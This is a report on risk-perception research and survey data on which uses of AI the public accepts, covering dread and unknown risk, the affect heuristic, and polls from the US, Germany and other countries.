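# How public perceptions of different kinds of AI shape the politics of safety regulation

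## How do people judge the risk of a technology?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is a loose name for computer systems that do tasks normally requiring human thought, such as recognising a face or writing a letter. Governments are deciding how strictly to regulate these systems. Public feeling about AI affects which rules legislators propose and pass, and it depends a good deal on which kind of AI people have in mind.

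Narrow AI is built for one kind of task, such as looking for tumours in breast scans. Generative AI, such as the chatbot ChatGPT, produces text, images, sound or code. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as the newest flagship model from OpenAI or Google. Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that outperforms the best humans at almost everything, from running a laboratory to negotiating a treaty. These categories overlap. Most frontier models are also generative, and a general-purpose chatbot does the work of narrow AI when a hospital uses it only to summarise patients' notes.

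The harms of AI differ as much as the systems do. Everyday harms, such as a lost job or a higher power bill, are ones that people can see happening now to themselves or to people like them. Catastrophic risk is the risk of mass death, human extinction, or humans permanently losing control. Safety regulation means binding rules, such as required testing or limits on development, meant to stop advanced AI from causing severe harm. Whether anger about everyday harms can produce safety regulation depends partly on how people judge risk, which psychologists had studied for decades before chatbots became widely used.

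### Thirty hazards, nine questions

The engineer Chauncey Starr had proposed using economic data to infer the public's tolerance for risk from the dangers people already accept and the benefits they get in return. In *How safe is safe enough*, the American psychologists Fischhoff, Slovic and colleagues (1978) instead asked people directly. They gave 76 members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, a list of 30 activities and technologies that ranged from swimming and food colouring to handguns and nuclear power. Their method became the psychometric paradigm, in which researchers ask people to rate many hazards on many qualities, then look for the few dimensions that underlie the ratings.

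*What makes risk acceptable* (Fox-Glassman and Weber, 2016) repeated the exercise, using almost the same procedure, with 75 American adults recruited online in August 2013. One group ranked the 30 items by the risk of dying from them, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the others in proportion, so that 20 meant twice as risky. A second group did the same for benefit to society. Both groups then judged whether each item's present risk was acceptable, too high or lower than it needed to be, and how many times safer or riskier the item should be.

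Participants then rated each risk on nine seven-point scales. These covered whether people take on the risk voluntarily, whether death is immediate or comes years later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well science understands it, and whether skill or care can avert it. They also covered whether the risk is new or old, whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people can think about it calmly or have a gut feeling of dread, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

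Averaging the answers gives a table of 30 rows and nine columns, and many of the columns contain much the same information. In the 2013 ratings, the hazards rated least understood by scientists were mostly also rated least understood by the people exposed to them (a correlation of 0.85), and the dreaded hazards were mostly the ones rated deadly (0.75). Factor analysis uses this overlap to replace the nine scales with a smaller number of new ones. Each new scale, or factor, is a weighted sum of the old ones, with the weights chosen to keep as much of the variation between hazards as possible. *Perception of Occupational and Environmental Risks and Hazards among Mineworkers* (Alrawad, Lutfi and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from miners in Jordan and Egypt. A hazard's score on the first factor is 0.91 times its dread rating, plus 0.85 times its immediacy rating, plus 0.82 times each of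 its control and catastrophe ratings.

Two factors, dread risk and unknown risk, usually suffice to describe how people judge hazards. Dread risk is high for hazards that people feel are uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. Unknown risk is high for those that seem new, unobservable and poorly understood, with delayed effects. The two factors accounted for 80% of the variation in the nine scales in 1978 and 84% in 2013. They were less distinct in the 1978 study than textbooks suggest, because gut dread loaded about equally on both. The clearer split comes from later studies, which Paul Slovic, one of the 1978 team, summarised in a 1987 article in *Science*, "Perception of Risk". Slovic plotted 81 hazards by dread and unknown risk, and nuclear power scored high on both.

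Slovic also reported that the higher a hazard scored on the dread axis, the more people wanted its risk reduced, and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce it. The characteristics that make up dread may explain this. Someone who did not choose a danger and cannot avoid it by being careful has few places to turn except the state, and a danger that kills thousands at once leaves no chance to learn from small accidents.

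The link between perceiving a risk and wanting a law to reduce it has held up worst of any part of the model. In 1978, the riskier people found an item, the more they wanted its risk cut, with correlations of 0.75 and 0.66 in the two groups. In 2013 the same correlations were 0.19 and 0.25, too weak to distinguish from chance. Fox-Glassman and Weber's respondents rated handguns the riskiest item on the list, yet on average they asked for no change. That average may hide disagreement, because the method used would also give "no change" if ten people wanted guns to be ten times safer and ten would accept them being ten times riskier. The sample was small, but people ranked the 30 risks in almost the same order as 35 years earlier, so the perceptions themselves look solid.

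### Two kinds of radiation, two kinds of poison

The 2013 respondents judged nuclear power quite differently from medical X-rays, and pesticides quite differently from antibiotics. Yet nuclear power and X-rays both carry a risk from ionising radiation, and the average American gets far more radiation from medical imaging than from power stations. Pesticides and antibiotics are both chemicals made to kill living things, and both end up in the human body.

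| | Nuclear power | X-rays | Pesticides | Antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk (lowest item = 10) | 64 | 20 | 31 | 20 |
| Perceived benefit to society (lowest item = 10) | 58 | 44 | 32 | 62 |
| Dread (7 = most) | 5.28 | 2.49 | 3.67 | 2.29 |
| Kills many at once (7 = most) | 5.97 | 2.01 | 3.81 | 2.44 |
| Involuntary (7 = most) | 5.08 | 3.86 | 4.57 | 3.78 |
| Controllable (7 = most) | 2.19 | 3.52 | 3.30 | 4.04 |
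| Unknown to science (7 = most) | 2.47 | 2.32 | 2.81 | 2.44 |

Scientific ignorance explains almost none of this, since the values in the last row barely differ. Control and choice explain more. Patients can refuse an X-ray or ask why they need one, but people who live downwind of a reactor have no similar opportunity.

Ratings of benefit are harder to interpret. Respondents rated antibiotics nearly twice as beneficial as pesticides, as one would expect, but they also rated nuclear power as more beneficial to society than X-rays. They were scoring the total benefit to everyone. An X-ray benefits the person who takes the dose, while a reactor supplies cheap electricity to a region and concentrates the danger in one district. Later versions of the dread factor include this uneven split between those who bear the risk and those who benefit.

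Trust also matters, but none of the nine scales measures it. Most patients believe that the doctor who orders their X-ray or writes their prescription is on their side. Fewer people feel that way about a utility or a chemical company. Trust probably matters most when people know the least about a technology. Pauer (2024) describes an influential proposal that people who feel they know little about a hazard rely on the opinions of others they trust.

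### When liking a thing makes it seem safe

People tend to judge riskier technologies as less beneficial. For example, those who think nuclear power is very risky usually also think it isn't very useful. In reality, risk and benefit are, if anything, positively correlated, because people seldom keep using something that is both dangerous and useless. The leading explanation for the pattern in people's judgments is the affect heuristic, according to which people judge both risks and benefits from one overall good or bad feeling about the technology.

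*The taxonomy of risky activities and technologies* (Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey, 2025) found a very strong inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit in individual answers, after the same 382 people rated both for 24 items, including newer worries such as fake news. The founding study by Fischhoff and colleagues had found little systematic relation between the two, and the 2013 repeat found none. But in both of those studies one group rated the risks and another rated the benefits, so the researchers could not compare each person's two opinions.

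People's judgments of risk and benefit are inversely correlated, but the correlation alone does not show that feelings cause it. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) ran two experiments to test this in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*. In the first, people made judgments under time pressure, which leaves less room for analysis, and the inverse relation got stronger. The second gave people information about only the risks or only the benefits and tested whether their judgment of the other changed.

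Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, reran the second experiment with 1,552 adults, half American and half British. Participants rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on ten-point scales, read a short text, and rated them again. After a text that stressed high risk, perceived benefit fell by 1.01 points, although the text made no claim about benefit. A text that stressed low risk raised perceived benefit by 0.74, and one that stressed high benefit lowered perceived risk by 0.62. People who read that a technology had little benefit rated it less beneficial, but they did not rate it any riskier (a change of −0.14).

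So the effect is real and lopsided, but it may not be emotional. Efendic and colleagues point out that neither they nor the original team showed that a change in feeling caused the change in judgment. People may simply be treating "risky" as a synonym for "bad".

### Outrage, and how worry travels

Peter Sandman, an American consultant on risk communication, summarised much of this in a 1980s slogan: risk equals hazard plus outrage. Hazard is what a safety engineer calculates, the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Outrage is how people feel about everything else, such as whether anyone asked them first, who profits, whether the company lied, and whether it apologised. Outrage has no units, so the sum can't be calculated, but the distinction is useful. A small hazard can come with enormous outrage, and a company that answers an angry town with mortality statistics has not addressed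 what the town is angry about. Sandman's list also covers fairness and the behaviour of whoever is in charge more fully than the nine scales do.

Outrage spreads from the people directly affected to people who were never in danger. In *The Social Amplification of Risk*, Kasperson, Renn and colleagues (1988) set out to explain why events that experts regard as minor sometimes cause strong public concern and large economic damage. They argued that a hazard's effects depend on how society handles news of it. After an accident, journalists, officials, scientists, campaigners and neighbours pass on accounts of it, each emphasising some parts and playing down others. People who hear these accounts may stop buying products, sue or demand rules, and their reactions harm other firms and sometimes a whole industry. The same process can also lead people to worry little about a large risk, such as dying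 on the road.

The standard example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody outright but badly damaged confidence in the nuclear industry and led to tighter rules. Slovic argued that people treat accidents as signals. They learn nothing new about trains from a crash that kills dozens, but a small mishap in a system that few understand suggests to them that its operators don't understand it either and that worse accidents will follow.

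The 2013 survey may also show amplification. Its ratings of private flying were two points closer to "kills many at once" than in 1978, and its ratings of skiing were 1.44 points closer. The survey took place a few weeks after an airliner crash in San Francisco and after heavy coverage of two fatal avalanches. Fox-Glassman and Weber suspect that the news caused these shifts, but their data cannot show whether it did.

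### Averages and individuals

Lennart Sjöberg of the Stockholm School of Economics has been the sharpest critic of the psychometric paradigm. In *Factors in Risk Perception* (2000), he estimated that the model explains only about 20% of the variance in raw data, meaning individual answers before averaging. Another critique, *A Discussion of the Limitations of the Psychometric and Cultural Theory Approaches*, gives the same figure and attributes the model's apparently greater explanatory power to a "statistical illusion" created by the use of mean values. The model may explain as little as 15% of the variance in people's demand that a risk be reduced, according to Times Higher Education's *Signed-up members of the at-risk register*.

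Averaging people's ratings before testing a model can greatly exaggerate how well it explains individual answers. Suppose, for illustration, that the true average ratings of different hazards have a variance of 1, and individual answers vary independently around each average with a variance of 4. A model that predicted every average perfectly would explain 1/(1 + 4), or 20%, of the variance in individual answers. If the ratings were first averaged over 76 people, the variance around each true average would fall to 4/76, and the same model would explain 1/(1 + 4/76), or about 95%, of the variance in the averaged ratings.

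Defenders of the psychometric paradigm accept the critics' calculations but dispute their conclusions. Brauner (2024), in *Mapping acceptance*, describes the data as a spreadsheet with one row per person and one column per technology. Column averages describe technologies, and row averages describe people. Many critics had both stopped averaging and changed the question, from why people fear reactors more than bicycles to why one person fears reactors more than another does. Bronfman, Cifuentes and colleagues (2007), in *Accounting for Variation in the Explanatory Power of the Psychometric Paradigm*, separated these two changes in a study in Santiago, Chile, and found that each lowered the model's explanatory power by about the same amount.

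*Participant-focused analysis* (2008) found that the classic factors explain differences between people better than earlier work had suggested. Among the miners in Jordan and Egypt, three of the scales explained more than 35% of the variance in individual answers, but Sokołowska-Pohorille and Rey found only modest support for the two factors in individual data. On balance, the model explains fairly well why the public treats one technology differently from another, but it is poor at predicting which people will be upset.

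Sjöberg also criticizes the scales for what they omit. Adding a factor for "unnatural risk" improved the model considerably, and Sjöberg (2002), in *Perceived information technology risks and attitudes*, named a sense of "Tampering with Nature" as an important influence on whether people accept a technology. The nine questions were written in the 1970s with hazards like reactors and power mowers in mind, so they may well miss something about how people judge conversational AI.

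### What the theory predicts for AI

The X-ray comparison implies that people will judge AI far more by who uses it and for what than by how it works. If so, they would accept a narrow system that reads a scan at a doctor's request, for the patient's benefit, as calmly as they accept X-rays. But they would be hostile to the same kind of software when an employer or a government agency uses it on people who never agreed to it and gain nothing from it.

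If the affect heuristic holds, people's opinions about AI's benefits should be linked to their opinions about its dangers. People who enjoy using a chatbot should also think it safe, and news of one kind of harm should make AI seem less useful in general. Merely persuading people that an AI product is useless should not make them afraid of it.

Time will probably reduce the perceived risk of AI less than companies might hope. Between 1978 and 2013, nuclear power fell from an extreme position on unknown risk to tenth of the 30 items, but it still had the highest dread rating. In the same data, people, if anything, judged the better-understood hazards to be riskier. Familiarity may therefore make AI seem less strange without reducing any dread people feel about it.

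Under the theory of social amplification, a single incident could have effects far beyond the damage it does directly, and worry about one kind of AI may spread to others. A scandal over a companion chatbot, for example, might make people somewhat warier of AI that reads hospital scans.

Theories of risk perception make conflicting predictions about catastrophic AI risk. Critics describe superintelligence as uncontrollable, involuntary, fatal and catastrophic. These traits nearly define dread risk, so Slovic's finding predicts strong demand for strict rules. Sandman's formula predicts more concern about everyday harms, because outrage needs somebody to blame and somebody who has already lost out. The rating studies cannot settle the question. They ask people to rate each hazard on a list, so they do not measure salience, which is how important people think an issue is compared with others,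 or whether anyone would go to a meeting about it.

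## Which uses of AI does the public accept?

Research on risk perception suggests that people judge AI by who uses it and for what, so they probably don't have a single opinion about AI in general. Pollsters still ask for one, and few define the term, which means the answers depend partly on what respondents have in mind.

### What people mean by "AI"

In February 2026 the Pew Research Center asked US adults for the first time which technology the term "AI" brings to mind. Chatbots were the most common answer, and about one person in ten named robots or science fiction (Gottfried, Bishop and Anderson, 2026, *What do Americans think AI is?*). When a survey asks about AI in general, many Americans are therefore probably thinking of chatbots.

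In *From tools to thieves*, Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025) asked Americans to complete the sentence "AI is like ...". In each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024, they recruited about 1,000 people through Prolific, a website where people take surveys for pay. After discarding answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, they had 11,790 metaphors. Software grouped answers with similar meanings into about 50 clusters, and the researchers merged these by hand into 20.

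The most common metaphors were a tool such as a calculator (10%), a brain (10%), a search engine (9%), an assistant (8%) and a robot (8%). Fifty-seven people (0.5%) compared AI to a thief, and that metaphor predicted lower trust in AI. During the study, comparisons to a teacher, a friend or an assistant became more common, while those to a computer or a search engine became rarer. To measure how human-like each metaphor was, the researchers had a language model estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit the sentence better than "it". "AI is a teacher" counts as human-like because "he is a teacher" is likelier than "it is a teacher". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34%. Warmth scores, based on how close each answer was to a list of warm or cold words, rose by 41%, and competence scores fell by 8%.

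The warmth scores deserve some scepticism, because the method rated "It grinds my gears" and "Shoddy thief" as warm and "Like an imaginary friend" as cold. These errors may average out over thousands of answers. The bigger limits are that the data stop in August 2024 and that paid online survey-takers probably know more about AI than other people, even when they match the population in age, sex and education. Still, how people picture AI does seem to matter for trust. Demographics and use of AI tools explained 12% of the variance in trust, and adding the metaphors and scores raised that to 21%.

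The term "artificial intelligence" also affects how people see a system. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, run with mostly British participants before ChatGPT existed. In one, each of 397 people saw one of ten names for a decision-making system, such as "artificial intelligence", "algorithm" or "computer program". People thought "artificial intelligence" was less familiar and less controllable than "computer program", and more human-like than most of the alternatives. Calling a system AI therefore moves it towards the feared end of both the unknown-risk and the dread-risk scales.

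The same people then rated how well the system could do each of 13 tasks compared with a human, on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 meant equally well. The system's name made no detectable difference to these ratings. They differed by at most 0.2 points across the ten names, but by as much as 1.8 points across the tasks.

In the other experiment, 622 people read about a system that made a decision about a worker. They trusted the decision more and thought it fairer when the text called the system an "algorithm" rather than "artificial intelligence". Pollsters who ask about "AI" may therefore get somewhat more hostile answers than those who ask about an algorithm that does the same job.

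People also often use AI without realising it. *Most people don't know they're using AI in their everyday apps* (Jones, 2025) reports on a survey of 4,000 US adults, which the think tank Brookings dates to late 2024. The polling company Gallup ran it with Telescope, an investor in AI. In the week before the survey, 99% had used at least one product with AI in it, such as Siri, Google Maps or Netflix, but 64% did not realise that they had used AI.

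That 64% reflects more than ignorance. Gallup and Telescope counted any product with AI features, and someone who watched a film on Netflix can reasonably deny having "used AI" that evening. Most respondents recognised voice assistants as AI, but fewer recognised weather apps, maps or streaming services. Much of the narrow AI that people use without complaint may therefore not come to mind when a pollster asks about AI.

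### Acceptance, use by use

Asking about specific uses avoids much of this problem. In June 2025 Pew asked 5,023 US adults what role AI should play in ten areas. *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* (Kennedy, Yam and colleagues, 2025) reports the results below. The remaining respondents in each row answered "not sure" or gave no answer. Pew did not tell respondents what kind of system to imagine, so the last column is only a rough classification.

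| Use | AI should play at least a small role (%) | AI should play no role (%) | Usual kind of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting the weather | 74 | 12 | Narrow |
| Searching for financial crimes | 70 | 13 | Narrow |
| Searching for fraud in benefits claims | 70 | 15 | Narrow |
| Developing new medicines | 66 | 18 | Either |
| Identifying suspects in a crime | 61 | 22 | Narrow |
| Providing mental health support | 46 | 36 | Generative |
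| Selecting who serves on a jury | 33 | 47 | Narrow |
| Deciding how to govern the country | 27 | 60 | Either |
| Judging whether two people could fall in love | 19 | 66 | Narrow |
| Advising people about their faith in God | 11 | 73 | Generative |

"At least a small role" is a low bar, and no more than about a third of Americans wanted AI to play a big role in anything on the list, including weather forecasting. Acceptance of scientific uses also varied by education. Among people with a postgraduate degree, 85% accepted a role for AI in developing medicines, compared with 52% of people who had not gone beyond high school. But majorities at every level of education wanted AI to play no role in matchmaking.

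Within health care, public acceptance of AI depends on the task. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) draws on a Pew survey of 3,488 US adults conducted in June 2026. Of the tasks in the survey, respondents were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding health insurance claims. They were fairly comfortable with AI doing administrative work, but for tasks like diagnosis and treatment, 60% were uncomfortable with it and 30% were comfortable. Many accepted AI only if a human reviewed its work.

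The public is less accepting of AI in creative and expressive work. Kennedy (2025), in *From political speeches to songs, how would Americans react*, described seven situations in which people learn that AI helped produce something, such as a speech, a song, a painting or a news article. Reactions leaned negative in all seven, although many people had no opinion.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked what effect AI will have over the next ten years in 13 areas of American life. Its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports net scores, the percentage who expect a positive effect minus the percentage who expect a negative one. Only medical research had a positive score, at +41 (57% positive, 16% negative). Government services (−7) and education (−11) were mildly negative, and the creative arts (−21) and mental health (−31) more so. Jobs (−46), children's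 safety online (−50) and personal privacy (−63) scored lowest. The Center asked about seven areas in February and March and the other six in June and July, so small gaps between areas mean little.

These scores do not rank uses of AI, because some of them are for things that AI might damage, such as privacy and children's safety. People's expectations of losing privacy can produce a very low score, but we can't tell from it which systems they blame. A negative score also doesn't mean that people want a ban. The creative arts scored −21, even though 22% of respondents expected AI to help the arts and another 24% expected as much good as harm.

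Opinions also varied with experience of AI. Among people who had used AI "many times" or "almost every day" in the past month, education (+13) and government services (+12) were also rated positively, though they were not in the full sample. Views on privacy barely differed, with 69% of these heavy users expecting AI to harm it, compared with 68% of people who had not used AI that month.

### More use, the same worry

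In Pew's February 2026 survey, 49% of American adults said they had used a chatbot, up from 33% in 2024 (Guskin and Schreier, *Americans are increasingly using AI bots*, 2026). Of the 5,119 people surveyed, 40% thought AI would make society worse, and 59% did not trust companies to handle it responsibly (The Next Web, *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots*, 2026).

Other counts of users are higher. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found in May 2026 that 65% of US adults had used a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, in the past week. Pew's 49%, from three months earlier, covers any past use, so it should be the higher figure. Three months is too short for that much growth, so differences in the sample or in what counted as use must explain most of the gap. Both surveys still show use rising quickly.

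Worry has not risen with it, or fallen. Since 2021 Pew has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned, and Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) contains the whole series:

| Survey | More concerned (%) | Equally both (%) | More excited (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37 | 45 | 18 |
| December 2022 | 38 | 46 | 15 |
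| July–August 2023 | 52 | 36 | 10 |
| August 2024 | 51 | 38 | 11 |
| June 2025 | 50 | 38 | 10 |
| June 2026 | 52 | 37 | 9 |

National concern about AI rose by 14 points in the first months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, then stayed at that level for three years even as chatbot use became common. Pew's 2021 question described AI as programs that learn human tasks, so the 2021 row is not quite comparable. Chatbots plausibly changed what people understood "AI" to mean, in which case the rise reflects that change as much as a change in opinion.

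People who use AI more tend to worry about it less. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026), 54% of people who had not used AI in the past month expected it to be bad for the United States, compared with 29% of heavy users. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for party, age, gender, education, income, race and religion. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like AI may use it more.

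In Pew's 2025 survey, a third of adults under 30 said they interacted with AI several times a day or more, while over half of those aged 65 and above did so less than several times a week. Yet young adults are the most likely to expect AI to be bad for society and for themselves, according to McClain (2026), in *How opinions and use of AI differ by age*. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share of people aged 18 to 29 who believe AI does more harm than good rose from 36% to 47% in a year, compared with a rise from 31% to 39% among all adults. Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, links the change to fear for jobs, which more experience with chatbots is unlikely to remove.

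In Pew's 2025 survey, Americans who rated the benefits of AI to society as high were about as likely as respondents overall to rate its risks as high. Of all respondents, 57% rated the risks as high, 25% rated the benefits as high, and 15% did both, so about 60% of those who saw high benefits also saw high risks. The affect heuristic would predict a lower share, since it implies that people who see great benefits in AI see little risk. Pew's three broad categories may hide a weak inverse relation that finer scales would reveal.

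People can also have mixed feelings about their own use of AI. In Rainie and Anderson's survey, most chatbot users reported generally good experiences, such as learning new things. But 51% felt they were being lazy or taking shortcuts at least some of the time, and 39% thought they were becoming too dependent on the answers. Among all adults, 69% expected AI to weaken the bonds between people. In a 2025 Pew survey, 73% of Americans were willing to let AI help with their daily tasks at least a little, but 61% wanted more control over how it is used in their lives.

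### Does the public accept narrow AI and distrust generative AI?

Some evidence suggests that people like narrow AI and dislike generative AI, though this may be too simple. The most accepted uses in Pew's table, forecasting the weather and searching for financial crimes, are narrow. The least accepted, giving religious advice, is something a chatbot would do. Concern also rose when chatbots arrived, and people react badly to AI songs and speeches.

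But the same table shows that the public doesn't readily accept every narrow use of AI. Matching couples and picking jurors are both narrow prediction tasks, yet Americans were less willing to accept AI in either than in mental health support, which AI now provides mostly through chatbots. Gallup's respondents thought AI worse than people at driving a car and at making hiring recommendations. The share who rate AI drivers worse than people has fallen seven points since 2023, but opinion of AI in hiring hasn't changed. The 13 tasks in the label experiment were also all narrow, and their ratings ranged from about 3.8 for predicting the weather to 2.1 for evaluating job interviews and 1.9 for diagnosing mental illness.

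People's acceptance of a use does not depend only on how well they think the machine performs, either. Those mostly British participants thought that machines identify faces better than people do. When Pew asked Americans about using AI to identify suspects in a crime, most accepted some role for it, but only 23% wanted that role to be big.

There are exceptions on the generative side too. Translation ordinarily counts as generative because the system produces text, and it was the most accepted health care task in Pew's 2026 survey. Deciding an insurance claim is closer to classification, the classic narrow task, and it was the least accepted. Homework help was the only task for which Gallup found a growing share of people who thought AI was better than a person (29%, up from 26%). A weather app may run on narrow or generative AI, and most people would not know or care which.

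A better distinction is between AI that gives people something to use and AI that judges people or takes their place. People can use, check or ignore a forecast, a candidate drug or a translation. An AI that predicts whether two people could fall in love is judging them, and an AI religious adviser takes on a relationship that most people think belongs to humans.

The story about Chris is the best evidence for this line, because Langer and colleagues randomly assigned people to versions of it. In one version, the system sent Chris to check a machine part in a factory. In another, it evaluated Chris's performance in a call centre from the content and tone of recorded calls. Whatever the system was called, people thought its work assignment was as fair as a human manager's, but they thought its evaluation was less fair than a manager's. Both systems are narrow, so the kind of AI can't explain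 the difference.

Searching for benefits fraud and identifying suspects are exceptions, since both involve judging people and majorities accept both. The wording may account for some of this. "Searching" and "identifying" suggest leads for a human investigator to follow up, whereas the insurance question was about AI "deciding". Most respondents also probably don't imagine themselves as the suspect, but nearly everyone in the United States has an insurance claim to worry about. This would fit the older finding that people mind risks more when they haven't chosen them. Driving is also an exception, because a driverless car doesn't judge anyone, but its passenger gives up control.

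Public acceptance of AI may fall as the matter becomes more personal, the machine's decision becomes more final, and respondents become more likely to be subject to it. This is an after-the-fact interpretation of polls that were not designed to test it. Researchers have since tried to separate such factors with statistical models of acceptance.

A lack of technical knowledge does not seem to explain the pattern. In 2024 Pew asked the American public and 1,013 AI experts working in the United States the same questions, and the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly collection of AI data from the Stanford institute HAI, compares their answers. Experts were far more optimistic on most subjects. For example, 84% expected AI to improve medical care over 20 years, against 44% of the public. But their optimism dropped on the same subjects as the public's. Only 22% of experts expected AI to improve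 personal relationships, and 11% expected it to improve elections, about the same as the public's 9%.

### Different countries, different moods

Nearly all of these figures are American, and Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 23,216 adults in 30 countries in March and April 2025, and 59% agreed that AI products have more benefits than drawbacks. More than 80% of respondents in Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore expected AI to change their lives profoundly within three to five years, and people in these countries were more excited than nervous. People in North America and most of Europe were more nervous than excited. But according to Stanford HAI, the share of people who think the benefits outweigh the drawbacks has risen since 2022 by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France and 5 in Britain.

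Optimism and worry about AI can grow together in other countries, as they can in one person. In India, the share of people who were nervous about AI rose by 14 percentage points between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise in any country surveyed, while the share who were excited rose by two.

People in some other countries are more open than Americans to AI in personal relationships. In a survey by Ipsos and Google, 52% of respondents worldwide felt at least some excitement about using AI for companionship, and more than a fifth of people in Nigeria, India and the United Arab Emirates chose the most enthusiastic answer. Americans (36%) and Canadians (34%) were the most likely to feel no excitement about it. The distinction between AI that is useful to people and AI that replaces them may therefore describe public opinion better in North America than in Nigeria or India.

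Online samples in poorer countries tend to include too many young, urban and educated people, who are likely to be keener on AI. This can't fully explain the greater enthusiasm for AI in these countries, because a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries about AI at work, by the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, also found more use and more trust in emerging economies, even after adjusting for age and education.

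Trust in government varies by country in much the same way. Ipsos found that 81% of people in Singapore and 76% in Indonesia trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, compared with 39% in Britain and 31% in the United States, the lowest of any country surveyed. Pew's international survey that spring put American trust at 44%, so the level depends on the question, but even in that survey more Americans distrusted their government on AI than trusted it.

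In Annenberg's summer 2026 survey, 68% of Americans said that the government had done too little to regulate AI, and 8% said that it had done too much. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Bull, 2026) describes an October 2026 poll in which 64% held that view. But in Pew's February survey, 67% did not trust the government to regulate AI. Many Americans must therefore want more regulation of AI from a government that they do not trust to regulate it.

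## What explains the difference between accepted and rejected AI?

Several research teams have gone further than the polls by asking people to rate dozens of AI uses on a few qualities, such as risk and benefit, and on how good or acceptable each use is overall. The researchers then use regression to find the weighted sum of the qualities that best predicts the overall rating. The weights show which qualities go with acceptance, and the share of variance explained shows how much of the difference in overall ratings between uses the qualities account for.

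### Risk and benefit in Germany

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, asked 1,100 German adults to each rate 15 of 71 short statements about what AI will do or be in ten years. Participants rated how likely each development was, how risky it was for them personally, how useful it was, and whether it was positive or negative. The scale below runs from −100 to +100, with 0 as neutral.

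| In ten years, AI ... | Likely | Risky | Useful | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| improves our health | +20 | +5 | +31 | +24 |
| is a conversation partner in elderly care | +34 | −6 | +26 | +18 |
| carries out medical diagnoses | +47 | +21 | +32 | +16 |
| drives cars independently | +69 | +36 | +22 | +4 |
| creates valuable art that people trade for money | +15 | −11 | −38 | −16 |
| destroys humanity | −20 | +42 | −29 | −43 |
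| decides on hiring, promotion and dismissal | +25 | +58 | −30 | −46 |
| is misused by criminals | +68 | +68 | −27 | −66 |

The average statement scored +35 for risk, −5 for usefulness and −20 for overall value. Only 16 of the 71 statements had a positive value.

Perceived risk and benefit together explained 96.4% of the variance in value across the 71 statements, with weights of −0.504 for risk and +0.710 for benefit. Because the scales all have the same length, a ten-point rise in perceived risk goes with a fall of about five points in value, and the same rise in perceived benefit goes with a gain of about seven. For medical diagnoses, the weighted sum is (−0.504 × 21) + (0.710 × 32), or about +12, compared with an actual value of +16.

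The perceived likelihood of a use of AI had no significant relation to how positively people viewed it. Germans thought driverless cars and criminal misuse of AI were almost equally likely, but they were neutral about the first and strongly disliked the second.

Individuals who saw more risk in AI also tended to see less benefit (a correlation of −0.64), as the affect heuristic predicts.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared these answers with those of 119 academic AI researchers, most of them in Germany. The experts saw less risk than the public (+19 against +35) and more benefit (+15 against −5), though their average verdict was still slightly negative (−4). When the team predicted each person's overall verdict from their average risk and benefit ratings, benefit counted about twice as much as risk for the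 public (0.703 against −0.361) and about three times as much for the experts (0.623 against −0.195).

The two groups mostly agreed about which developments were better or worse, with a correlation of 0.86 between their value ratings. The experts rated driverless cars much higher (+50 against +4) but AI dividing society much lower (−78 against −40), so they weren't more optimistic about everything. The comparison is limited because the team recruited the experts through its own contacts and about 450 invitations, and people who build a career on AI have reasons to like it besides what they know about it.

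### Five qualities in the United States

Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) suspected that people also judge AI on moral grounds, beyond its risks and benefits. For *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, they drew up 100 applications, half of them personal, such as asking a chatbot for relationship advice, and half organisational, such as using AI to grade students' work. Twenty of the 100 concerned how people treat AI, such as thanking or deleting it.

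Each of 589 Americans saw 12 AI applications and marked which of five descriptions applied to each: risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or likely to make people less accountable. They then rated how acceptable each application was, from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable). Average ratings ranged from 1.31 for letting AI decide on launching nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

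The share of people who ticked each description predicted 91.4% of the variance in acceptability, while a formula using only risk and benefit predicted 69.6%. The researchers predicted each application's acceptability from a formula fitted to the other 99, so a formula could not score well just by fitting the data it was tested on.

They also fitted separate formulas for different kinds of application. For organisational uses, it is:

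acceptability = 5.92 − (1.64 × risk) + (1.05 × benefit) − (2.27 × dishonesty) − (2.62 × unnaturalness) − (0.99 × reduced accountability)

Each quality is measured as the share of people, from 0 to 1, who say a use has it, so a use that everyone calls unnatural scores 2.62 points lower than an otherwise identical use that nobody calls unnatural.

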